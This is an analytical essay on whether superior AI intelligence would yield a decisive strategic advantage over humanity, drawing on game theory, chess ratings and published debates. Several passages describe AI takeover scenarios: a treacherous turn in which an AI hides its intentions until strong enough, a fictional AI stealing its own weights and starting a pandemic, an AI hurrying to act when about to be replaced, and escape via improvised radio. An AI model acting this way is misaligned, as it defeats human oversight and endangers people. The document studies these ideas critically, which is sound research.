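# When superior intelligence fails to confer a decisive strategic advantage

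## What it means for greater intelligence to decide a contest

In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), a careful person can draw every game against a perfect machine. Even if the machine is better at everything else, it can't win, because the person has a correct reply to each of its moves. The same person would almost always lose at chess to a strong program. Writers on AI risk disagree about which game a conflict between humans and a more intelligent AI system would resemble, and the answer affects how dangerous such a system would be.

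A person needs little skill to draw at noughts and crosses. If the squares are numbered 1 to 9 from top left to bottom right, and the machine plays X and opens in the corner at 1, the person has to take the centre, 5, because every other reply loses. If the machine then takes the opposite corner, 9, the person must avoid the two remaining corners. A nought at 3, for example, lets the machine play 7, which threatens to complete both the left column at 4 and the bottom row at 8, and the person can't block both. A nought on any side square keeps the draw. After a nought at 2, the person threatens to win at 8, so the machine has to block there, and each block then creates a threat that the other side must block (7, 3, 6, 4) until the board is full. A few rules cover the whole game: completing a line when possible, blocking the opponent's lines, watching for double threats, and otherwise preferring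 the centre and then the corners. There are only 765 essentially different positions, and a player who handles them correctly would gain nothing from greater intelligence.

### Intelligence and other advantages

Intelligence here means skill at choosing actions that reach a goal. This definition excludes other advantages that can win a contest without making anyone more skilled at choosing, such as resources (an extra rook), information (a glimpse of an opponent's poker hand) and position (an army on a hilltop facing one in the valley). Speed is harder to separate from intelligence, because a program that thinks a thousand times faster can do more thinking before each move and so tends to pick better moves. Still, a fast opponent has less of an advantage over a defender who can take a week to decide than over one who has to answer within a second.

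Real cases usually mix these advantages, which makes them poor evidence about intelligence alone. In a discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a reading-group post on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a reader named Joshua Fox pointed to the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men with better technology defeated millions. Others answered that the Spaniards also carried diseases to which they were immune, and that many local rebels joined them. Fox granted that the diseases were an accident but counted alliances and hostage-taking as part of the Spanish advantage. That division seems fair, since recruiting an enemy's subjects takes skill, unlike being immune to a disease.

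Intelligence can also help a player get the other advantages. A clever player may earn money, gather information, or move to a stronger position before the decisive fight. But this takes time, and opponents can use that time to prepare.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Writers on AI risk worry most about an outcome much larger than a win in any single contest. Bostrom's 2014 book calls it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other respects large enough for its holder to "achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sotala (2018), *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*). The holder has to prevail over every rival, including rivals who join forces against it, and leave none of them able to undo the result.

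The atomic bomb gives a sense of how high that bar is. In 1945 only the United States had nuclear weapons. Fox suggested that it could have used them to dominate everyone else, by attacking Soviet cities and building more bombs while the Soviet Union was still off balance. Another reader, writing as Lumifer, doubted this because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, and losing a few cities might only have prompted it to overrun the rest of Europe. Nobody can settle this counterfactual, even though a monopoly on the most destructive weapon ever built ought to be about as clear a case as history offers. Grace added that even if the country as a whole could have dominated the world, any small group inside the bomb project would have found it hard to do so.

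A small group's main obstacle is its size. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a dissenting note to the same post that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a lead still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. By Christiano's estimate, a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. It would then match a 10-trillion-dollar enterprise, which Christiano conceded is still only a modest fraction of world output. A team with 100 billion dollars would need a hundredfold increase to reach the same size. A commenter called diegocaleiro objected that a project needn't outproduce the world if it can steal from it, or if it can defeat the world's armies, which are a small part of the economy. Christiano thought it more likely that others would seize a dominant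 firm's assets by force than that the firm would get away with large-scale theft. Both agreed that a sudden, unexpected jump in capability would be the dangerous case.

A strategic advantage in this sense belongs to an actor that pursues one plan. Grace also points out that all the copies of an AI program might together be far more capable than humanity and still have no such advantage, because different owners could be running them for different ends.

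An AI system could be dangerous without a decisive advantage. Sotala proposes a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning one that could kill ten million people or more. An AI could reach this threshold without being superhuman at everything, if it were good enough at something like biological or cyber warfare. It might also act before it was ready. If two AI systems could each take over the world given enough time to prepare, each has a reason to act before the other does, even with poor odds of success. So even if humans would win a war against an AI, many of them could die in it.

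### The value of a game

In game theory, a game is zero-sum when one side's gain always equals the other side's loss, as in chess or poker, so the players have nothing to bargain over. Intelligence can't change whether a game is zero-sum. Most dealings between people are non-zero-sum, because both parties can gain from a trade and both can lose from a war. Grace gives the example of a lone inventor of writing, who might have considered keeping it secret to seize power but probably should have shared it. When both sides can gain that much from cooperating, it may be a mistake to ask which is clever enough to beat the other.

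A two-player zero-sum game has a value, which is the result each side can guarantee whatever the other side does. In a game like noughts and crosses, where both players see the whole board and nothing depends on chance, backward induction gives this value. The method first scores each finished board +1 if X has won, −1 if O has won and 0 for a draw. It then works back one move at a time, giving each position the highest score among the next positions if X is to move and the lowest if O is to move. In the game described earlier, after crosses at 1 and 9 and a nought at 5, O has six squares to choose from. The two corners score +1 and the four sides score 0, so the position scores 0. The empty board also scores 0 when the method is carried back to the start.

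That number depends on the rules, not the players. But a player is guaranteed it only if they can find the right moves. Many people suspect that chess is also a draw under perfect play, yet beginners still lose at it.

In a 1913 paper on chess, the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo set out to define a winning position without appealing to what a "perfect player" would do. A position is won for White if White can force a win against every defence. If White can't force a win but can put off defeat forever, the position counts as a draw. If White can do neither, Black can force a win. Every position therefore falls into one of these three classes, though Zermelo couldn't tell which one contains the opening position of chess. Schwalbe and Walker translated the paper in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (1997) and found no backward induction in it, although textbooks often credit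 Zermelo with the method. The earliest proof by backward induction seems to be in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book.

Zermelo cared more about how long a forced win could take, and claimed that it never needs more moves than the game has positions. The Hungarian mathematician Dénes Kőnig found a gap in the proof, and László Kalmár closed it in 1928–29. Knowing that a game has a value, meaning a fixed result under perfect play, doesn't tell us what that value is. Researchers call a game solved when they have proved what the result is. Epstein (2022), in *Playing for More than the Win*, distinguishes programs that get the best result in every game, from either side of the board, from programs that only guarantee one player a win or a draw. Noughts and crosses, checkers and Othello are all draws under perfect play. A program of the first kind is trivial to write for noughts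 and crosses, but checkers and Othello took far more work to solve.

Backward induction fails when the players choose at the same moment, since neither can respond to what the other has done. Matching pennies is the simplest game of this sort. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails. If the coins match, Even takes both, and if they differ, Odd does. Any habit is a weakness here, because an opponent who spots it can exploit it. But suppose Even is a person who tosses the penny instead of choosing, and Odd is a machine of any intelligence that shows heads with probability *q*. When the toss lands heads, Even gains *q* − (1 − *q*) on average, and when it lands tails, (1 − *q*) − *q*. Each happens half the time, and the two cancel whatever *q* is:

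½(2*q* − 1) + ½(1 − 2*q*) = 0

The machine can study its opponent for years and still do no better than break even. In 1928 von Neumann proved that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options has a similar limit, called its value, once the players may randomise. Write K(*x*, *y*) for the first player's average winnings when the players use random mixtures *x* and *y*. The value is a number *v* for which there are mixtures *a* and *b* such that K(*x*, *b*) ≤ *v* ≤ K(*a*, *y*) for every *x* and *y*. By playing *a* the first player gets at least *v* on average, and by playing *b* the second player concedes no more than *v* on average. According to *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, the French mathematician Émile Borel had earlier suspected that some games have no value even with randomising.

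This protection depends on the machine being unable to predict the coin. If it could predict the toss correctly 60% of the time, it would win an average of a fifth of a penny per round. People who try to randomise in their heads are somewhat predictable, mostly because they switch between heads and tails too often. The protection also holds only on average. Someone who stakes everything on a single round of matching pennies has a 50% chance of losing it all, and a struggle for control of the world might well have only one round.

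### Ratings and headroom

The value of a game describes perfect players. For imperfect ones the usual yardstick is the Elo rating, a measure of playing strength in which the difference between two ratings gives the expected score. If the opponent's rating is higher by *d* points, the weaker player's expected score per game is

1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With equal ratings this comes to one half, and at a gap of 400 points it comes to 1 in 11.

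*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, by the blogger titotal, works out a much more lopsided case. titotal was rated about 1100 and the chess program Stockfish 14 an estimated 3549, a gap of 2,449 points. Dividing by 400 gives 6.12, and 10 to that power is about 1.3 million, so titotal could expect to score one point in every 1.3 million games. The formula is crude for gaps this large, as titotal says, and the real chance is probably lower, about the same as the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program. The figure also assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal usually won.

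Headroom is the gap between the best current performance at a task and the best performance possible. A competent adult has none left at noughts and crosses, so no machine can open up a rating gap there. Chess had a good deal of headroom, since even after centuries of study the best humans played well short of what was possible. In titotal's comparison, Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, was rated 2853, almost 700 points below Stockfish, which gives him an expected score of about 1 point per 56 games.

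There are three main views on what this implies for a conflict with a more capable AI system. The first is that a much smarter side will find some way to win, even if nobody on the losing side can say beforehand what it will be. titotal attributes this view to Robert Miles, who compared humanity to a chess amateur facing a grandmaster and thought it pointless to discuss the details of the fight. The second is that many of the contests that matter have little room for improvement or depend on unpredictable events, so intelligence stops helping beyond a certain level. The third is that the gap in intelligence would matter, but defenders would make up for it with numbers, resources and AI tools of their own. titotal suggests, for example, that humans working with a less intelligent but more controllable AI might beat a much more intelligent rogue one. People who hold these views disagree about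 how much room for improvement is left in activities like hacking, persuasion and war, and whether the smarter side has to follow any rules. They also disagree about whether defenders would notice the threat while they still had the larger share of the world's resources, whether defending is easier than attacking, and whether the defenders' AI tools would stay on their side.

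## The view that a much smarter side will find a way to win

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the best-known defender of the idea that humans would lose a conflict with a much smarter AI system, even though nobody can say how. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, agrees, and chapter 6 of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is titled "We'd Lose". They compare the fight to "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military" (quoted in Kraus's 2025 review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

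According to this argument, we can often tell that the stronger player will win without knowing which moves it will make. The real world allows so many actions that we can't list everything a smarter AI might try, or prove that some goal is beyond it. If we block one plan, it may still reach the same goal another way. It can also hide its intentions until it is strong enough to win. The argument assumes that the AI's goals conflict with ours, which is a separate dispute.

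### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a better chess player than "Mr. G", a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, and would guess the same next move for either. But because he believes Kasparov is better, he expects Kasparov to win the game. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can be confident of getting there without being able to predict each turn.

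Anyone who could predict a stronger chess player's every move could play just as well by making those moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a site that hosts much of Yudkowsky's writing about AI, applies this to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in the 1990s. Suppose someone playing Deep Blue assigns a probability to each of its legal moves, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those same probabilities. The person's predictions for the two programs are then the same on any single turn. But if Deep Blue makes a move the person gave only a 2% chance, the move is probably stronger than they realized and their position worse than they thought, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably just a bad one. So a person can know something about who will win that isn't contained in their probabilities for the individual moves.

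This part of the case is sound, but the confidence needs a basis. Kasparov had a long record of beating strong players. As Yudkowsky points out, the visitor has to know that the friend wants to reach the airport, can plan a route and knows the city. There also has to be a road. Nobody has seen an AI system take over the world, so confidence that one could do it has to rest on theory or on its record at other tasks. Arbital also accepts that the reasoning can fail in a very simple and closed domain, where humans may already know the best play. For example, an observer who bet on the perfect noughts and crosses machine to win would lose the bet.

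### Rich domains

The argument therefore works only if the real world is unlike noughts and crosses. Yudkowsky calls a domain "rich", relative to human intelligence, to the extent that it meets two conditions. First, its possible strategies are too numerous and too irregularly arranged for humans to find all the best ones by searching. Second, humans don't know enough about how the domain works to easily prove that some event can't happen or that some goal is out of reach. Chess on a sealed board meets the first condition, but its rules make it easy to prove that many things can't happen. For example, a lone king can never give checkmate, however clever the player is.

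In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky describes "logical" chess, in which the universe consists only of a board and two players, and the rules of chess are the laws of physics. In the real world, one player can also bribe, drug or shoot the other. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* adds bribing the referees and sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. Its most exotic suggestion is a program that uses badly designed circuits as a radio to get onto a nearby wireless network, where it builds a smarter program. AI systems have cheated at chess in practice, though by simpler means.

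Yudkowsky concedes that logical noughts and crosses is "definitely, indisputably a narrow domain", but he doesn't extend this to a game played in the physical world. In an example from *Cognitive uncontainability*, a machine that could get online might offer a bystander 20,000 dollars to punch its human opponent. Yudkowsky argues more generally that everything in the universe affects everything else, so even a pebble thrown on Earth pulls slightly on the Moon. This argument seems insufficient, because an effect is useful only to someone who can control it. Arbital includes this qualification in its discussion of the pebble.

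An agent is "cognitively uncontainable" in a domain when humans can't hold all its possible strategies in their heads or say precisely what it can and can't do there. Yudkowsky (2015) notes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. So an uncontainable agent needs both a rich domain and the means to exploit it, and a program that can only output chess moves has very few such means.

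The stronger form of uncontainability involves facts that humans don't know. People in the 11th century wouldn't have recognised a drawing of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house, because they didn't know how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* says that when an AI has this kind of advantage, we may be unable to set a low upper limit on how well it could do.

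Arbital proposes that almost any superintelligence has at least a one-in-three chance of being uncontainable. The exception is a system whose options are no more complicated than reporting whether statements follow from the standard axioms of set theory. A one-in-three chance is plenty of reason for caution, but it doesn't justify expecting defeat. Even if a system were certain to be uncontainable, that would only mean humans couldn't rule out a winning plan, and concluding that one exists would take a further assumption.

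*The problem* (2025), MIRI's introduction to the risk of extinction from AI, argues that our ignorance of what a superintelligence would do doesn't make good outcomes as likely as bad ones, just as a lottery player doesn't have a 50% chance of winning because the only outcomes are winning and losing. But ignorance doesn't make bad outcomes likely either. MIRI expects them because it thinks most goals an AI might have would be very bad for humans, which is a claim about the AI's goals rather than its ability to achieve them.

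Some real domains also have limits that humans understand well. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* gives the example of energy. Physics constrains energy production so tightly that whatever a superintelligence built, even fusion plants or superconducting power lines, would probably be something humans had at least considered. Richness therefore varies between domains, and someone planning a defence can ask which domains an attacker would need, though this doesn't show that humans would be safe.

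### Blocking one route to a goal

Defenders might find a real limit in laboratory experiments, which take time however fast an AI thinks. An AI might have to wait months to learn whether a new weapon works. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accepts this and compares it to a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the trip takes 72 minutes and is only 2.5 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast car couldn't make it more than three times as fast.

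The supplement then argues that better thinking can replace some of the experiments. An AI could get more out of data humans already have, or run many rough tests at once instead of one slow, reliable one. It could also take its ten best guesses about how something works and build a device that would function whichever was right.

One of the supplement's examples is the Human Genome Project, which planners expected to take 15 years and cost 3 billion dollars. It finished two years early (about 13%) and 300 million dollars under budget (10%), after better methods let researchers map most of the genome in the last two years. Savings that small are weak evidence that the bottleneck vanished. Einstein's general theory of relativity is a better example. It already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong, so careful physicists had good reason to accept it before the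 1919 eclipse provided new data.

A made-up calculation shows how much the number of routes could matter. If an AI has ten independent plans and each has a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

If defenders block three of the plans, this only falls to 79%. But the calculation assumes that the plans fail for unrelated reasons and that a failure has no consequences for the AI. If all ten plans require the AI to stay unnoticed, and it has an even chance of doing so, its overall chance of success falls to about 45%. If humans would shut it down after the first failed attempt, it gets only one try, with a 20% chance of success.

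So a defender does best to look for something that every route to winning needs. Time, physical equipment and secrecy are plausible candidates. The unpredictability of chaotic systems might also be an obstacle to every route, though an AI could get around it by choosing plans that don't depend on long forecasts.

### Choosing when to fight

An AI that can wait doesn't have to try a plan with a 20% chance of success. Bostrom's book describes "cognitive superpowers" that a superintelligence might have, such as hacking, manipulating people and making money quickly. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, includes in its summary of them the ability to plan well enough to avoid any takeover attempt that humans could detect and stop. Bostrom calls the moment when such a system drops its cooperative behaviour a "treacherous turn". Yudkowsky therefore expects no long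 war. *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* records his prediction that a smarter entity that didn't care about humans would find and use ways to kill them "quickly and reliably".

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that slow progress wouldn't help much. They imagine people who enslave young dragons, and say that once the dragons mature, they will "look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) quote this in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* and object that it ignores everything that happens while a technology develops. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can notice problems and fix them.

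In the dragon story, though, dragons who behave well until they mature give their owners nothing to fix. So it matters whether immature AI systems would misbehave where people can see it. An AI that judged its own strength poorly might well act too early and get caught. Competition could also push an AI to act early because, as Sotala argued, rival AI systems each have a reason to act before the other does. An AI whose developers were about to replace it would have a similar reason to hurry.

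This view also assumes that an AI could stay hidden for long enough, which Kraus finds strained in the book's own story. In it, an AI called Sable steals a copy of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), gets access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Its developers do no real safety testing, even though it has been thinking in a language they can't read. Intelligence agencies notice its cyberattacks but blame human hackers. Kraus points out that more careful researchers, or tighter security at the AI company and the laboratories, could have made each stage harder.

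### Humans and other animals

Defenders of this view often point to humanity's power over other species. Bostrom's book opens by observing that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and suggests that the fate of humans would depend on a superintelligence in the same way. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares makes the same case with chimpanzees. MIRI's Malo Bourgon, interviewed on the podcast Clearer Thinking, imagined an AI as far above humans as humans are above ants, and thought it would "probably" have a decisive advantage over everyone else.

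Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that humans owe their power to individual intelligence. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from knowledge that many generations discovered and passed on, and from his ability to coordinate with millions of others.

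The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2023) likewise argues that humans now rely entirely on a large body of accumulated knowledge. Isaac Strain's 1854 expedition into the Darién jungle of Panama had ample supplies and willing men, but the men couldn't master the basics of finding food there. Henrich thinks small-brained monkeys from another forest would have done better. According to *How Culture Makes Us Smarter*, no one person could design even a kayak from scratch.

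Accumulated knowledge also explains two of the comparisons Yudkowsky and Soares rely on. The cavalrymen of 1825 were presumably about as intelligent as modern soldiers, and people in the 11th century were intelligent enough to understand an air conditioner, but both groups lacked discoveries that others made later. Like the Spanish conquests in the Americas, these cases show what a lead in technology can do. They apply to AI only if greater intelligence would quickly produce such a lead and the AI could keep it to itself.

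Grace thinks an AI somewhat smarter than any one person probably couldn't outdo whole societies at making weapons. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann's help. Such an AI would do better to sell its work like everyone else, and the proceeds might go to its owners.

But Grace doesn't think this settles the matter. AI systems can read most of what humans have written, and they would probably be better than humans at absorbing it and at coordinating with each other, so they might benefit from culture even more than people do. Another problem for the reply is that chimpanzees have had as long as humans to accumulate knowledge and have accumulated very little. Some difference between the two species' minds must explain this, even if it lies in communication and imitation rather than individual problem-solving. Grace's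 remaining objection is mainly about scale. All the world's AI systems together probably couldn't take over if they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but they probably could if they matched a million human civilisations.

Other species also support the argument less than the gorilla example suggests. Grace observes that elephants are far more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them. Among humans, people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, a modest return for a large difference in test scores. One could object that humans are too similar for their differences to be good evidence, but Grace points to chess, where about 2,000 Elo points separate the best human players from the worst. Estimates of the gap between an amateur and a player who moves at random run from 400 to 2,800 points, so the human range is not obviously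 small.

### What could count against the view

Barnett and colleagues object that Yudkowsky and Soares make no predictions that anyone could test before a superintelligence exists. They mainly mean the book's account of what AI systems would want, but the objection also applies to the claim that a superintelligence would win. A takeover could happen only once, and if it succeeded, nobody would be left to record the result. Years without an attempt would also be weak evidence against the claim, because an AI waiting until it was ready would look the same from outside as a harmless one.

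The chess version of the claim doesn't have this weakness, because players can repeat the contest. In March 2016 the Go program AlphaGo was beating Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in games that human experts thought were even until the program won. Yudkowsky drew lessons from this about what superhuman play looks like in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016). AlphaGo then lost the fourth game, and Yudkowsky added a note that the loss had at least partly invalidated the post.

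Similar tests are possible well short of a takeover. It would count against the view if AI systems kept getting more capable but stopped gaining ground against human defenders in open-ended contests such as hacking. Evidence that AI systems often make clumsy attempts to escape human control, and seldom wait for a good opportunity, would also count against it. Yudkowsky could reply, perhaps correctly, that a much smarter system would behave differently, but each such reply makes the prediction depend more on theory and less on a track record like Kasparov's.

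## The view that many contests leave little for extra intelligence to gain

Greater intelligence helps a side only if there are better moves for it to find. Some writers think that in many important activities, such as running a company or predicting an election, humans have already found most of the good moves, or chance matters too much for better moves to make much difference. If so, an AI system could be far more intelligent than any human and gain little from it.

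### Which tasks leave room for improvement

Grace describes three kinds of task that leave little room for improvement. In the first, we know what the best performance looks like and can get close to it. For example, a machine can't solve a Rubik's cube much more reliably than a person who knows the method. In the second, people already get most of the value there is. Grace puts forks at 95% as good as they can be. In the third, doing better quickly becomes intractable, because it takes too much computation or the system is too chaotic to predict. Grace thinks AI probably can't forecast the weather much further ahead than humans can.

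Grace expects far more room for improvement where humans use poor methods. People can hold only a few digits in their heads, so someone before calculators might have guessed that machines would beat us at arithmetic. Grace's own thinking about the economy seems to borrow intuitions about how water flows, which is probably not the best way to do economics. Grace also sees room for improvement in work where thinking time is the bottleneck and finishing twice as fast is twice as good, and in tasks, possibly including chess, where theory suggests that the best possible performance is far above anything yet seen.

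In contests between opponents, the returns to skill needn't run out, because a lawyer benefits from any improvement that the other side's lawyer hasn't matched. But if both sides improve equally, "incredible virtual prosecutors meet incredible virtual defense attorneys", as Grace puts it, and the verdicts stay much the same. Hacking and war are contests of this sort, so it isn't very reassuring that forks are already nearly perfect. A small lead may also be enough to win. One commenter on Grace's essay argued that an AI only slightly better than humans at business could outcompete most of them almost at once.

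Grace guesses that there is "a lot" of headroom overall but doesn't think this is obvious. So the list is more useful for asking which of an attacker's tasks have a ceiling than as a reason to think humans are safe.

### Diminishing returns at long horizons

The best-developed argument for a limit on what extra intelligence can gain concerns long-term planning. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accept that AI will surpass humans at software engineering, hacking and much of science, but doubt that it would gain a similar lead at strategies that take years and involve many people.

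Barak and Edelman start from prediction. Suppose that guessing the usual temperature for the date is wrong by 4 degrees on average, whether the date is tomorrow or next year. A good weather model might be wrong by 1 degree tomorrow and 3 degrees in a week, but its error eventually reaches 4 degrees too. A better model starts with a smaller error and may take longer to reach 4 degrees, but beyond that point extra skill or computing power gains nothing over the simple rule. They support this with historical data on weather forecasts, whose accuracy has improved over the years but still falls sharply for dates further ahead. They expect companies and countries to behave in roughly the same way. They also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's advice to forecasters to concentrate on questions of middling difficulty, because simple rules are enough for the easy ones and no amount of effort helps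 with the hardest.

Barak and Edelman then compare two ways a company could use AI. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, which the directors can understand and later check. An AI chief executive might follow a plan that nobody else could assess, like a chess program that gives up its queen because it has found an answer to every possible reply. They think such plans would rarely work outside games, because each branch depends on events nobody can foresee.

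The weak point is the step from prediction to winning. A player can adjust its plan as events unfold, and many small advantages can add up. If a firm's better short-term decisions let it grow 1% a week faster than a rival of the same size, then after five years it will be

1.01²⁶⁰ ≈ 13

times as large as the rival, even if nobody in it ever looked more than a week ahead. Barak and Edelman would answer that the rival could use AI for its short-term decisions too, which is an argument about who has the tools and no longer about a ceiling. A commenter also pointed out that an AI would need only one long-term strategy that works, so it isn't enough to show that most of them fail.

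Barak and Edelman had another reason to expect AI to do best at short tasks: it is hard to train on long ones. Suppose a system gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. It will complete 37% of tasks with 100 steps (0.99¹⁰⁰) but only about 0.004% of those with 1,000, so on the longer tasks it will hardly ever get a reward to learn from. This obstacle has turned out to be less severe than it looked. In May 2026, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, acknowledged mounting evidence that AI agents can work for very long periods on certain tasks with little or no human help. Its example was Google's report that a team of agents had built an operating system for $917. Barak and Edelman would still call that a short-term goal, because people can test an operating system as soon as it is finished.

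### The test scores of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman also argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population on cognitive tests, about 3 standard deviations above the mean. They compare this prediction with Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests, from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
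|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |

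The heads of large companies earn three times as much as doctors but score lower on tests of cognitive skill. Barak and Edelman conclude that cognitive skill matters less in jobs with longer time horizons.

Requiring a result 3 standard deviations above the mean is too strict, though. No group in the table comes near that, and by the same reasoning intelligence wouldn't be key to medicine either. The table's conversions imply a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so meeting the requirement would take a score of 11, but the army's scale stops at 9.

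The comparison between occupations is also less clear than it looks. Heads of large companies score only 0.1 points below lawyers and political scientists. Among chief executives, average scores rise with company size, even though running a larger company presumably involves more people and longer plans. Barak and Edelman used their own judgment to divide jobs by horizon, and one commenter objected that scientists also follow long programmes. Richard Hamilton, for example, worked out an approach to the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology, long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

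Selection could explain much of the rest. Medical schools choose students largely by their exam results, so doctors would score well on tests even if the work itself didn't require it. Boards and voters look for other things as well, such as experience, contacts and the ability to win people's trust. Suppose a board rates 1,000 candidates on ten unrelated traits that matter equally, one of which is intelligence, and hires the person with the highest total. If the traits follow a bell curve, the best total will be about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's expected lead in intelligence is then

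3.24/√10 ≈ 1.02

standard deviations, which isn't far from the actual figure for heads of large companies. So their modest scores are what we'd expect if intelligence were one of about ten things that matter. In this simple model, a candidate 10 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence and average at everything else would roughly tie with the winner, and a still more intelligent one would be ahead. Real jobs may not work that way, because a brilliant chief executive whom nobody trusts might achieve nothing.

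Barak and Edelman found it implausible that companies would do better with smarter chief executives, because companies that pay so much could presumably hire smarter people if that helped. This is reasonable for the available candidates, but they are all human. The averages in the table run from 0.4 to 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and nobody can infer from them what would happen far outside the human range. Grace's comparison with chess suggests that the human range may be wider than it seems, which slightly supports Barak and Edelman's argument. But an army test doesn't measure the ability to read every document in a company or to attend all its meetings at once, and these may be an AI executive's main advantages.

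### Starting positions that nobody can win from

Even in a game with plenty of room for better play, intelligence may not make up for a bad start. The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel argues this in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, which compares an AI trying to conquer the world to the Kobayashi Maru, a *Star Trek* training exercise that no cadet can win. He imagines an AI a hundred times smarter than humans at everything we do. If it had to play chess with only its king and pawns, even an unpractised player could beat it by trading off pieces.

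Hoel's next example is StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources and build armies in real time. Hoel guesses that the best human players would probably beat the AI consistently if it started 30 seconds late. Thinking a hundred times faster wouldn't help the AI enough, because the game would still run at the same speed. Hoel compares a lone AI facing all of humanity to a StarCraft player who starts with a single drone on a map the opponent's bases already cover.

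The chess example is convincing, but it gives little indication of how large a disadvantage the AI would face in practice. Hoel assumes that the AI starts alone, with almost nothing. One reader replied that people might instead voluntarily hand decisions over to AI systems, until humans were the ones in the no-win position. This is probably the best objection to Hoel, since people have already begun doing this. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) points out that the US armed forces use AI widely and that many people let it answer their messages.

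Hoel also thinks the complexity of human society would defeat the AI's plans, and asks how it could conquer the world if it can't predict next week's weather. Another reader answered that a plan can be designed to work in any weather, and that intelligent people often control systems they can't predict. The same reader thought an AI would have little reason to try, because making itself a safe niche is much easier than conquering everyone. Hoel agrees that a superintelligence would recognise a hopeless position. But the AI might then wait for a better one, as Yudkowsky expects.

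### Forecasting and persuasion

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make the most specific claims about where extra intelligence stops helping. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that chess is a misleading guide to other tasks. They say humans lose to chess programs mainly because humans think slowly, which doesn't matter in most work. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole system.

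In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They think humans in both areas are already close to the "irreducible error", the error that chance makes unavoidable.

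A small calculation shows what such a limit would mean. Forecasters often measure error by taking the difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't) and squaring it. If an event has a 70% chance of happening and someone forecasts a probability *p*, their expected error is

0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*² = 0.21 + (*p* − 0.7)²

No forecaster can get the expected error below 0.21. A person who says 60% has an expected error of 0.22, so even a perfect forecaster would do only 0.01 better.

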